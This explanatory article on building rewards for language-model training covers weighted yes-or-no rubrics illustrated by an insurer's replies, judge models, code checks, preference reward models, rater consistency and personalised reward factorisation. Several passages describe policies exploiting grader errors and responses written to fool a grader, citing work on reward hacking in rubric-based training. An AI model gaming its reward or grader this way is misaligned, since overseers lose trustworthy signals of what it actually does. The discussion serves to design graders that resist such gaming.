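score = verdict × (0.5 + 0.5 × explanation)

A right verdict with a half-good explanation still scores 0.75, but any answer with a wrong verdict scores 0. The right formula depends on whether a good explanation is useful to the user when the verdict is wrong.

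### The insurer's rubric

A rubric extends the same idea to more requirements. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics that grade several qualities on a scale from "atomic" ones, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Yes-or-no criteria are easier to check against human judgments. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses them because human annotators can label them reproducibly, while a graded scale needs its own design and much more subjective calibration.

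Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn yes-or-no criteria into a reward with a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between a question with seven criteria and one with twenty. With a single criterion that code can check, the formula reduces to the right-or-wrong reward used for mathematics problems.

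Gunjal and colleagues gave their criteria four labels, each with a fixed weight: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). With those weights, the insurer's rubric could be:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the right clause | Essential | 1.0 |
| Gives the next step and its date | Important | 0.7 |
| Is under 120 words | Optional | 0.3 |
| Makes no promise of payment | Pitfall | 0.9 |

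The weights add up to 2.9. A reply that misses only the length limit scores 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90. A short reply that makes no promise but lacks both the clause and the next step, such as "Thank you for your message", still scores 1.2 / 2.9 = 0.41, because a reply can satisfy a limit or a prohibition by saying almost nothing.

The formula also lets a reply make up for one fault with other strengths. A reply that promises payment but meets the other three criteria scores 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69. One that cites the right clause and makes no promise, but runs long and omits the next step, scores 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66. The first reply ranks higher even though the insurer said never to promise payment. A rule without exceptions should therefore be a pass-or-fail condition instead of a weighted criterion.

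Some rubrics use negative weights for faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula in which a criterion "promises payment" with weight −0.9 adds 0.9 to the numerator when the judge finds no promise. This produces the same scores as the table above. The sign has to match the wording. For example, Gunjal and colleagues print a medical rubric with a pitfall that begins "Does not mention the risks" and has a weight of −1. Giving that wording a weight of +0.9 would reward the omission.

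### One verdict per criterion or one overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted average *explicit aggregation*. The judge model decides on each criterion separately, and a formula combines the decisions into a score. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge receives the reply and all the criteria with their labels, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1.

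Implicit aggregation needs fewer judgments. For 16 replies and four criteria, the insurer would need 16 ratings instead of 64 verdicts. It also performed better overall in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, who found fixed weights hard to tune and sometimes brittle. However, the insurer could not tell whether a promise of payment had lowered a reply's rating by one point or six. Explicit aggregation records which criteria each reply failed, which is useful when a claims handler disputes a score.

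Separate criteria can also make the judge more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) split the question of whether a coding agent had succeeded into three: whether it met the specification, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Using one criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and averaging the three scores gave 78.3%.

### Requirements nobody thought to state

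The four replies about the flooded kitchen are a useful test of the insurer's rubric. Reply A, which was long and said the insurer would pay, scores 0. Reply B, which cited the right clause along with a lot of general advice, scores 0.66. Reply C gave the right clause in two sentences and said a claims handler would decide, but it gave no date, so it scores 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76. Reply D, which gave only the clause number, also scores 0.76.

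Training would therefore reinforce C and D equally, although D is useless to the policyholder. The rubric has no criterion requiring a reply to answer the question, probably because this seemed too obvious to write down.

A careful judge model will not make up for requirements missing from the rubric, so the reward will omit them too. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, prompts its judge to apply one criterion as written, add no requirements of its own and ignore the answer's overall style. This makes scores more predictable, since the judge cannot mark replies down for faults the rubric does not mention.

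Chen and colleagues have a category for such criteria, which cover what users expect but never say. A policyholder, for instance, expects an accurate and relevant reply without having to ask for one. The insurer could add two criteria, each with a weight of 1.0: the reply answers the policyholder's question in plain words, and it states correctly what the clause covers. If reply C describes the clause correctly, it now scores 4.2 / 4.9 = 0.86, while D drops to 0.45 and "Thank you for your message" to 0.24. The accuracy criterion requires a correct statement because "contains no false statements" would be another criterion that an empty reply could meet.

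Adding criteria reduces the effect of the existing ones on the score. A promise of payment lowered a reply's score by 0.31 under the first rubric, but by only 0.18 under the second. The insurer should recheck its worst cases after every addition.

Unstated requirements are especially easy to miss when someone builds a rubric by comparing sample replies. Liu and Wang point out that this method can overlook anything that all the samples satisfy or all of them violate. If every early reply is polite, for instance, politeness will not show up as a difference, and later training could make replies less polite without lowering the reward.

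To avoid this, Liu and Wang trained a model to write rubrics from the instruction alone. Before writing any criteria, it infers what the user wants to receive, what the instruction requires, what a competent reader would expect, and how a response could seem relevant but still fail. The insurer can ask its claims handlers the same questions before showing them any replies.

### Four requirements for a good rubric

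Gunjal and colleagues set out four requirements for a rubric. It should draw on expert knowledge, and it should cover all the important qualities of a response, including common mistakes. It should give more weight to criteria that matter more. Each criterion should be self-contained, so that a judge can apply it without specialist knowledge or outside information.

"Cites the right clause" fails the last requirement, because the judge would have to know the policy to apply it. The criterion should name the clause, for example "Cites clause 4.2, on escape of water". The clause, the next step and its date vary by question, so the insurer needs a template that a claims handler, or a model given the handler's answer, fills in for each training question. The 200 questions set aside for the baseline should stay out of training.

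The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues are specific in this way. One question concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood, and the reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours. The rubric states that figure and the formula behind it, so the judge does not have to work out the dose. Their medical dataset has about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. A language model wrote all the criteria after seeing a reference answer to each question.

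### What prompt-specific rubrics added in training

To test these rubrics as rewards, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, generating 16 responses to each prompt and scoring them with GPT-4o-mini. In one comparison, they used about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 others.

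| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without a reward | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the response from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge rates the response against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric for each prompt, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric for each prompt | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric for each prompt, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

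Much of the gain over a plain rating came from expert knowledge. A reference answer alone raised the score by almost 8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added about 4 more. Rubrics written without a reference did no better than the reference alone. Model-written rubrics did 1.1 points better than human-written ones. That difference is too small to show that models write better rubrics, but it suggests that experts can supply good answers and let a model draft the criteria.

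HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, so it favours a model trained on rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions without this bias, the rubric-trained model beat the one trained on plain ratings by about 7% in relative terms. In the researchers' main medical experiment, the relative gain on HealthBench was up to 31%.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed rubric for all prompts, which gave equal weight to whether a response was correct, complete, concise and helpful. It did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. The researchers attribute this to the generic criteria not covering each prompt's requirements and common mistakes. The insurer still needs criteria for accuracy and relevance, but "the response is correct" gives a judge much less specific guidance than a criterion that names the clause.

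The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. In a separate set of runs, training with only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written pitfalls were too vague, since predicting a model's typical mistakes takes human experience. The insurer's rule against promises comes from such experience, so this result is no reason to drop it. Together, the runs suggest that looking for missing criteria is a better use of time than debating whether length deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.4.

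Rubrics also make smaller judge models more useful. When Gunjal and colleagues used the small model Qwen-7B as the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with plain ratings. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it scored 27.9% with rubrics and 25.3% with plain ratings.

### Dividing the work between code and a judge

Several projects in 2026 split the rubric so that code checks some criteria and a judge model checks the rest. The insurer could check its word limit with code alone, and the clause number with code and some help from a model.

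*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a system that Huawei built for questions about images. For a criterion with a checkable answer, a language model first extracts the relevant value from the response, and code then compares it with the target. The extracting model never sees the target, because it might copy it when the response does not contain the right answer. At the insurer, a model would extract the clause that the reply cites, and code would compare it with the claims handler's choice.

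The researchers tested the grader on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. On ordinary responses, it was 95.0% accurate with the code check and 95.3% without. On the bad ones, removing the check raised the share of undeserved passes from 11.5% to 15.1% for responses that never gave a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for responses written to fool the grader. An insurer that tested its grader only on typical replies would have seen no reason to add the check, but a model in training can find and exploit the grader's errors on bad responses.

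Liu and Wang let the judge model write and run short Python programs when a criterion needs counting or pattern matching. Their rubrics separate *hard rules*, which a response either meets or fails, from *principles*, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The formula is

score = number of hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

Because the second term is always below 1, a response that meets three hard rules beats one that meets two, no matter how well the other is written. But all hard rules count equally. If the insurer made both the word limit and the ban on promises hard rules, a reply of 121 words would lose as much reward as one that promised payment. The insurer would do better to make length a principle.

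Separate criteria can miss how well a reply works as a whole. For this reason, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, add an overall rating to the rubric score and the code score, with all three on a scale from 0 to 1:

reward = (rubric + code + α × overall) / (2 + α)

The coefficient α sets how much the overall rating affects the reward, and the researchers reduced it steadily during training. They wrote the rubrics and code checks from the prompts alone, before the model generated any responses, and reused them throughout. Training with this reward raised four models' average scores across five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The largest single gain was Qwen3-4B's rise from 59.4 to 79.8 in creative writing. The benchmarks covered instruction following and writing but did not test factual advice to customers.

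With an overall rating, the insurer could catch a reply that meets every criterion but consists of disconnected sentences. The rating would also bring back some of the generic preferences the insurer wanted to replace, possibly including one for long, reassuring replies. A low α would limit this effect.

### Comparing replies with one another

Some requirements are easier to judge by comparison. Claims handlers who can't agree on whether a reply sounds curt may still agree on which of two replies sounds more curt. Jia and colleagues, at Alibaba, built their system on such comparisons. The judge model lists the differences between two responses, then writes weighted criteria for them. It follows a fixed text that sets priorities and lists unacceptable failures. It gives each criterion a score from −2 to 2, depending on which response is better and by how much, and a program takes the weighted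 average. Each rule that code can check adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

For a group of 16 replies, the system picks one at random and compares the other 15 with it. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons.

Jia and colleagues trained the same model with three different rewards. The average score over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with their criteria applied to one response at a time, and 71.3 with the criteria applied to pairs of responses. Most of the pairwise version's gain over the conventional reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. Results on the other four ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 4.2, so the evidence for pairwise scoring is promising but depends heavily on one benchmark.

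A pairwise score measures only whether one reply is better than another. The insurer also needs to know whether a reply is good enough to send, which requires criteria that apply to a single reply. It could use comparisons for tone and keep yes-or-no criteria for the clause and the promise.

### Rubrics that change during training

Once every reply in a group meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects the advantages. *RARE* (2026) describes a method that replaces such criteria during training with new ones that target the remaining differences in quality. The method keeps the number of criteria and the maximum points fixed, so the reward keeps its scale. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the rubric writer trains alongside the policy, and its criteria appear to become more concrete over time. *MatrixReward* (2026) points out that weighting criteria by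 the importance people assign to them may not reflect how much the model can currently learn from each one.

These methods could be risky for a rule such as the ban on promises. Once the model stops promising payment, the criterion no longer contributes to learning and may be replaced. The model can then start making promises again without lowering its reward. The insurer should keep its prohibitions unchanged throughout training and let only the criteria for style and helpfulness change.

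It could also improve its rubric before training starts. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares candidate rubrics by using them on artificial pairs of responses, and discourages unnecessary criteria. The method improves the rubric for each prompt separately, so it needs more compute as the number of prompts and rounds rises. It also relies on a language model to decide which response is better, and that model may misjudge qualities it cannot verify.

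### Reward models that take written principles

A judge model can read a rubric because it follows instructions in general. Researchers have also trained reward models specifically to apply written principles.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. Because the principles vary between runs, the scores from several runs can be added together. The 27-billion-parameter model averaged 67.9% on a set of reward-model benchmarks with one run and 71.0% with 32. Using a second model to filter out poor runs raised this to 72.8%.

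Earlier tests by the same researchers suggest that good principles are harder to write than to apply. When they gave GPT-4o its own principles, its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When they kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8%. The smaller Gemma-2-27B gained more, from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the filtered ones. That filtering requires comparisons with known answers, which the insurer would have to collect. Principles that a model invents are also not based on the insurer's policy on promises.

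RewardAnything, an 8-billion-parameter model from Peking University and WeChat AI, ranks responses according to a principle that the user supplies. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (*RewardAnything*, 2025) trained it on about 4,000 examples, each with a principle, a prompt and a ranked list of responses, so the same responses could be ranked differently under different principles. On 50 principles not seen in training, the model ordered 81.9% of response pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4.1, 71.3% for the base model before this training, and 63.0% for a conventional Skywork reward model. Four language models, including GPT-4.1, produced the correct rankings by consensus, and human annotators then checked them. GPT-4.1's role in producing the rankings may have given it an advantage.

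The wording of the principle had a large effect. Each test pair matched a correct but plain response with a wrong but detailed one. A principle that only listed objectives ("Good responses should be accurate and detailed") could do worse than the almost empty "Good responses are preferred". The best results came from principles that also included a rule for resolving conflicts between objectives. A principle that put correctness first and used length only to break ties gave 81.6% accuracy, close to the 82.5% for a principle about correctness alone.

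"Replies should be short, cite the right clause and never promise payment" is the kind of list of objectives that did badly. A better version would rank the objectives. A reply that promises payment is always worse than one that doesn't. Among replies that don't promise payment, one that cites the right clause is better than one that doesn't. Length matters only between replies that are equal on both.

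The researchers also used RewardAnything as the only source of reward in training. They wrote one principle, that Qwen3-8B should refuse harmful requests gently and suggest alternatives, without refusing harmless ones, and trained it with GRPO on 2,000 prompts and no preference data. The tuned model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the original and still refused most harmful ones, more often with a constructive alternative. A model trained on the same prompts with a Skywork reward model did worse. The insurer could run a similar trial with a single paragraph of instructions before paying anyone to write rubrics for individual questions. However, it would still have to supply the clause that applies to each question, such as one about a burst pipe, because RewardAnything would not have that information.

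## Training a reward model on the user's own comparisons

When a quality such as tone is hard to describe in a rubric, the insurer can train a reward model on its claims handlers' choices between replies. The training uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as a generic reward model, but the comparisons come from the handlers rather than a general crowd.

### Collecting the comparisons

The prompts should come from real use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied when people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Its 87 participants judged responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, producing about 1,000 comparisons. Each session lasted roughly half an hour and paid $14 an hour, so wages for 87 sessions would come to about $600. The insurer could draw several hundred questions about different kinds of claim from its own records, leaving out the 200 it set aside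 for testing.

The responses should come from the model the insurer plans to tune, because a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a small simulation in which the true reward is known. The reward model started out accurate, but its accuracy fell quickly as training changed the policy, and the true reward rose and then declined. The researchers then retrained the reward model, giving more weight to the samples most relevant to the current policy. After three rounds, the policy was close to the best possible. The insurer could get a similar benefit by collecting a second batch of comparisons partway through training.

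Pairs are most informative when the two responses differ in the quality the reward model is meant to learn. In the memory study, a language model looked through 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the largest relevant differences. The insurer should first discard replies that fail its rubric. If one reply cites the wrong clause, the handler will reject it for that reason, and the insurer will learn nothing about tone from the choice. The two replies should also be similar in length, or the reward model may learn to score short replies higher when the handlers were choosing polite ones.

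Handlers should see each pair in random order and say how strong their preference is. The memory study used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

### Checking whether raters are consistent

The insurer should have two or more handlers judge some of the same pairs, and have each handler judge some pairs again a few days later. It needs both checks to tell why handlers disagree. If handlers repeat their own choices but disagree with one another, they have different tastes, and the insurer must decide whose taste to train on. If they don't repeat their own choices, the differences between the replies are probably too small or the question is unclear.

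People don't always prefer the same response when they compare a pair twice. Ten participants in the memory study judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

These figures limit how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose that people always pick a side, and that their two choices on a pair are independent draws with the same probabilities. If they repeat a share a of their choices, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting a single choice is

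(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a repeat rate of 68.0%, the limit on the reward model's accuracy is 80%. The limit is about 85% for the strong preferences and 71% for the slight ones. A reward model that scores 75% on the insurer's comparisons may therefore be close to the limit, but the insurer needs the repeat rate to know whether it is.

Consistency can also decline over longer periods. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an annotator who rated some images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings that differed were mostly one level apart. The researchers found that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, so the differences came partly from a change in standards.

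Some ratings hardly reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on their conversations with chatbots. One person rated the same neutral answer about Kanye West at 87 and later at 54. Another rated a response that merely repeated the prompt at 47 and then at 1. The researchers picked these examples because they were inconsistent, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

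### Fitting the reward model

The insurer can start from a plain language model or from a general reward model. A general reward model has already learned to recognise relevant and fluent answers, which leaves less to learn from a small dataset. Either way, the reward model should have the same base model as the policy if possible. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy when the two had different starting points. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used to train the policy.

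With few comparisons, most of the reward model's parameters should stay fixed. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) trained all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on one simulated person's choices in 64 situations. The model predicted 97.9% of the choices it had trained on but only 62.6% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised the data.

A common alternative is to keep a general reward model unchanged and train only a new final layer. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) did this with comparisons of Reddit summaries by 20 paid raters. The original reward model correctly predicted 56.8% of choices. Training the new layer on 100 comparisons from each rater raised accuracy to 60.0%, and using 150 from each raised it to 63.7%. These gains are modest for 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons in total, but summaries of the same post often differ only slightly.

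The memory study trained even fewer parameters. The researchers gave a language model ten comparisons at a time, including which response each participant chose, and had it propose criteria that might explain the choices. After merging duplicates, they had about 12 criteria, such as whether a response made unwarranted personal assumptions, and they fitted one weight to each. On 291 pairs with a clear preference, this reward model predicted 72.8% of choices by people whose judgments were not in its training data, compared with 59.6% for a general judge model and an average of 58.8% for general reward models. The insurer could use this method to turn its handlers' choices into criteria that they can read and correct.

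### Testing on pairs where the generic reward is wrong

The insurer should keep some pairs out of training and measure how many of them the reward model ranks correctly. No question should appear in both the training pairs and the held-out pairs, since the reward model could otherwise do well by recognising the question.

Overall accuracy can still be misleading because the generic and custom preferences match on most pairs. Suppose the insurer tests three reward models on 200 pairs, and the generic one ranks 160 of them the same way the handlers do.

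| Reward model | Correct on the 160 pairs where the generic model agrees | Correct on the other 40 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 160 | 0 | 80% |
| First custom model | 155 | 9 | 82% |
| Second custom model | 136 | 28 | 82% |

The two custom models have the same accuracy, but the first is nearly a copy of the generic one. Only the second has learned much about what the handlers want. If the test set had contained only pairs that the generic model ranks the same way as the handlers, the second model would have had the lowest accuracy of the three.

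Forty pairs are too few for a precise result. The second model's 70% on them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which would fall to about 7 points with 150 pairs. The insurer can collect more pairs by having handlers judge those in which the generic model gives a much higher score to the kind of reply handlers tend to reject, such as a long, reassuring one.

Some of these disagreements will come from handlers' mistakes. If handlers pick the reply they really prefer 80% of the time, even a generic reward that matched their preferences perfectly would disagree with 40 of their 200 recorded choices. If the handlers judged those 40 pairs again, they would confirm only about 8 of their original choices. The insurer should get a second judgment on every disputed pair before using that pair in the test.

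In the memory study, participants preferred the response that used their memories in the ordinary way 38.7% of the time and the response without memories 41.9% of the time. Automatic judges chose the responses with memories substantially more often than the participants did. A policy trained on such a judge's scores would probably learn to mention personal details more often than its users like.

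### One person with only a few comparisons

An insurer can pay its staff to make a thousand comparisons. A single user who wants a personal assistant to write in a certain way might make ten. Reward factorisation makes such small numbers useful by assuming that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same ingredients. A person's reward is a weighted sum of base rewards that everyone shares:

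person's reward = w₁ × b₁ + w₂ × b₂ + … + wₖ × bₖ

The base rewards b are learned once, from many people's comparisons. After that, only the weights w have to be learned for each new person. Recommender systems have long used the same idea to predict someone's film ratings from a few they have already given.

Suppose three base rewards measure brevity, informality and the use of examples. A claims handler who wants help drafting emails makes three choices, each between two drafts. For each choice, the table gives the chosen draft's score minus the rejected draft's score on each base reward.

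| Choice | Brevity | Informality | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more formal draft | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shorter draft with fewer examples | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| More formal draft with more examples | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Fitting starts with all three weights at 0, which gives each choice a probability of 50%. It then adjusts the weights to make the handler's choices more likely under the Bradley–Terry formula. Here, larger weights for brevity and against informality always make the choices more likely, so the weights would grow without limit. To prevent this, the fit subtracts a penalty, such as half the sum of the squared weights. With that penalty, the best weights are 0.59 for brevity, −0.59 for informality and 0 for examples. The weight for examples is 0 because the handler chose fewer examples once and more examples once, and the two choices cancel out.

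These weights give the first choice a probability of 77% and the other two 64% each. They also predict that if one draft scores 2 points higher on brevity than another and the two are equally informal, the handler will prefer it 77% of the time, however many examples it contains.

In each of the three choices, the handler traded one quality against another, so the choices don't show how the handler would react if one draft scored higher than the other on all three qualities. A pair like that would be the most useful to ask about next.

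### What LoRe and PReF found

LoRe, by Bose and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington, adds a new layer to a general reward model that stays fixed. The layer produces several base rewards instead of one score, and these are combined using each person's own weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Bose and colleagues trained the base rewards on one group of users and tested them on another, estimating each new user's weights from a few comparisons. The table shows the accuracy for the new users.

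| Dataset | Comparisons per new user | General reward model | One shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 9 | 76.1% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 57.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM favours LoRe because the benchmark's simulated users have preferences that are themselves weighted sums of ten reward models. PRISM is a better test because it has real people with varied opinions. With only about four comparisons per person, LoRe was 10 points more accurate there than a shared reward. When the users in the training group were included, LoRe's accuracy was 71.0% and the shared reward's was 62.5%.

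Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, developed a similar method called PReF. It chooses each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about a person's weights, as in the example above. PReF did as well with 15 such questions as with more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with one shared reward and with a separate reward model for each user. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF beat the shared reward by 10% to 15% on AUC, a measure of how well a model separates preferred responses from rejected ones. The separate models did badly because each had to learn everything from one person's answers, and they needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. On PRISM, using more than about six base rewards brought little improvement.

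Most of these users were simulated. Learning base rewards requires many people's opinions on the same responses, which few datasets contain, so the researchers used language models to play the users in one dataset and to fill in missing judgments in PRISM. They also ran a test with 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to set their weights and another 15 to evaluate the result. The volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's original 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The test did not include responses adapted to the average volunteer, so part of the gain may come from changes most people would like.

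PReF also did better than asking people to describe what they want. On PRISM, responses based on participants' own written instructions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses, using five answers per user, beat them 76.7% of the time. A language model judged these comparisons, but the result fits the idea that some preferences are easier to recognise than to write down.

An independent test was less favourable. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained several personal methods and one shared reward model on PRISM, all using a 0.5-billion-parameter base model. The shared model was 77.9% accurate, compared with 74.3% for PReF and 66.0% for LoRe. On Reddit summaries, LoRe was 82.6% accurate, the shared model 73.7% and PReF 65.3%. In the original experiments, Bose and colleagues had built LoRe on an existing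 general reward model, and Shenfeld and colleagues had added simulated judgments to PRISM. Whether factorisation beats a good shared reward model therefore depends on the set-up, and training a shared model on the same data is a useful check.

### Other ways to learn from little data

FaST, PersRM-R1 and test-time training take different approaches to the same problem.

FaST, from Naver Labs Europe, replaces learned base rewards with features that people can read. GPT-4o proposes 20 features, such as how much humour a response contains, based on a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions. A small language model scores every response on each feature, and the 20 weights are fitted to the person's choices. Fitting the weights for eight simulated users took about 7 seconds on a CPU, while training conventional reward models for them took about 50 minutes on a GPU. On a set of explanations,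 FaST was about as accurate with 16 choices as with 50.

In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a reward model that compares a response with a sample of the person's writing, reasons about the similarities in style and then gives a score. They trained it on about 17,200 artificial pairs and tested it on authors it had not seen.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, first tested a simpler method, putting a person's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt. When they swapped the labels on those comparisons, so that the prompt described someone with the opposite tastes, about 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The reward models used the text of the examples but mostly ignored which response the person had preferred.

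The paper's alternative, test-time training, stores the comparisons in the reward model's weights. For each comparison, it uses the model's internal representations of the two responses to adjust a weight matrix, so that responses resembling the chosen one score higher and responses resembling the rejected one score lower. Swapping the labels exactly reverses the adjustment, and in the same experiment it changed about 78% of predictions. The adjustment is a simple calculation that needs no separate training run, and scoring was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as with the comparisons in the prompt.

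| Method | Information from each person | Test | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaST | 64 choices | Actions in a fantasy game | 69.4% (chance: 33%) | Conventional reward model: 63.9% |
| FaST | 50 choices | Explanations | 75.3% (chance: 25%) | Conventional reward model: 72.0% |
| PersRM-R1, 7B | One writing sample | News articles | 93.8% | Base model before training: 77.6% |
| PersRM-R1, 7B | One writing sample | Emails and essays | 94.6% | Base model before training: 75.8% |
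| PersRM-R1, 7B | One writing sample | Kinds of writing not in training | 92.3% | Base model before training: 72.4% |
| Test-time training, 0.5B | Past comparisons | UF-P-2 | 75.4% | One shared reward: 49.9% |
| Test-time training, 0.5B | Past comparisons | UF-P-4 | 64.0% | One shared reward: 58.4% |
| Test-time training, 0.5B | Past comparisons | PersonalLLM | 61.3% | One shared reward: 48.8% |

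Accuracies from different rows are not comparable. PersRM-R1 has the highest figures, but its task is to recognise an author's style, and some of the wrong answers in its data are off-topic. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well or slightly better without special training. People also don't always want to read the style they write in. Someone who writes long emails may want short answers.

Even tests with the same name can differ. A shared reward predicted 86% of new users' choices in LoRe's version of PersonalLLM, but only 49% in the version that Wang and colleagues used. The gain over a shared reward on the same test is therefore more informative than raw accuracy. For test-time training, this gain ranged from 6 to 26 points. The strongest alternative, meta reward modelling, learns starting weights that adapt well to a new user (*One Adapts to Any*, 2026). It was 3 to 6 points less accurate than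 test-time training on the same base model.

These tests of FaST and test-time training used only simulated users. FaST is the easiest to inspect, which would matter to the insurer if a handler wanted to know why the assistant had become so formal.

### Limits of personal rewards

Factorisation reduces how many comparisons each person has to make, but someone still has to supply the data for the base rewards. An insurer with 40 claims handlers has too few people to discover the main differences in taste from their data alone. It could either have all 40 answer the same questionnaire and use features proposed by a language model, as FaST does, or adapt base rewards that someone else has trained.

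A weighted sum also cannot represent a preference that none of the base rewards measure. If a handler likes numbered steps and no base reward responds to layout, two drafts that differ only in layout will get the same score whatever the weights, and more answers from the handler will not change that. Wang and colleagues suggest that this restriction limited the performance of meta reward modelling in their tests. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism in *P-GenRM* that personal reward models reduce preferences that vary with the situation to a small, fixed set of principles.

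One alternative gives each user a small adjustment to the reward model's weights, with part of that adjustment shared by all users. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.65% accuracy on Reddit summaries with this method, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier one. The method doesn't remove the limit entirely, because its mathematical guarantee includes an error that depends on how much users' preferences differ.

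People with unusual tastes can still benefit. Thonet and colleagues simulated Grog, an aggressive fantasy character for whom GPT-4o's suggested actions were mostly too polite. The suggestions labelled as his favourites scored 2.87 out of 5 for how well they suited him, compared with an average of 3.46 across characters. After training on those same choices with FaST, the model's own suggestions scored 3.30. Because the features covered what made Grog different, the weights could capture the direction of his preferences, and training could then go further in that direction than any option on the questionnaire.

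The insurer can look for such people by checking separately how accurately the rewards predict each handler's choices. If the personal reward predicts someone's held-out choices no better than the shared reward does, the base rewards probably miss what that person cares about, or the person's choices are inconsistent. The insurer can tell which by repeating some comparisons and checking whether the person chooses the same way again.

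Preferences that change are easier to deal with because a new set of weights takes seconds to fit. The insurer could ask each handler a few questions every few months and give recent answers more weight. A policy already trained on the old reward would still need retraining. PReF avoids this by leaving the language model unchanged and using the personal reward to guide each response during generation.

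### What a preference profile reveals

A stored profile may be only six or twenty numbers, but it can reveal a lot about its owner. Recommender systems use the same mathematics, and *RAID* (2025), which proposes a defence against attacks that infer personal attributes, cites earlier work that inferred users' gender from their ratings. A profile that records a liking for simple explanations, or for a particular political tone, could be just as revealing, even with the owner's name removed.

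Other people may also learn about the owner from what the assistant writes. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) calls this behavioural leakage and notes that it can happen without access to the stored data. *InferPriv* (2026) measured it in assistants that handled routine messages. Averaged over five models, the rate at which recipients could infer a sensitive attribute from the replies was 16.8 percentage points higher than the rate of direct disclosure. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These assistants had access to personal facts, so a model with only a few style weights would probably reveal less.

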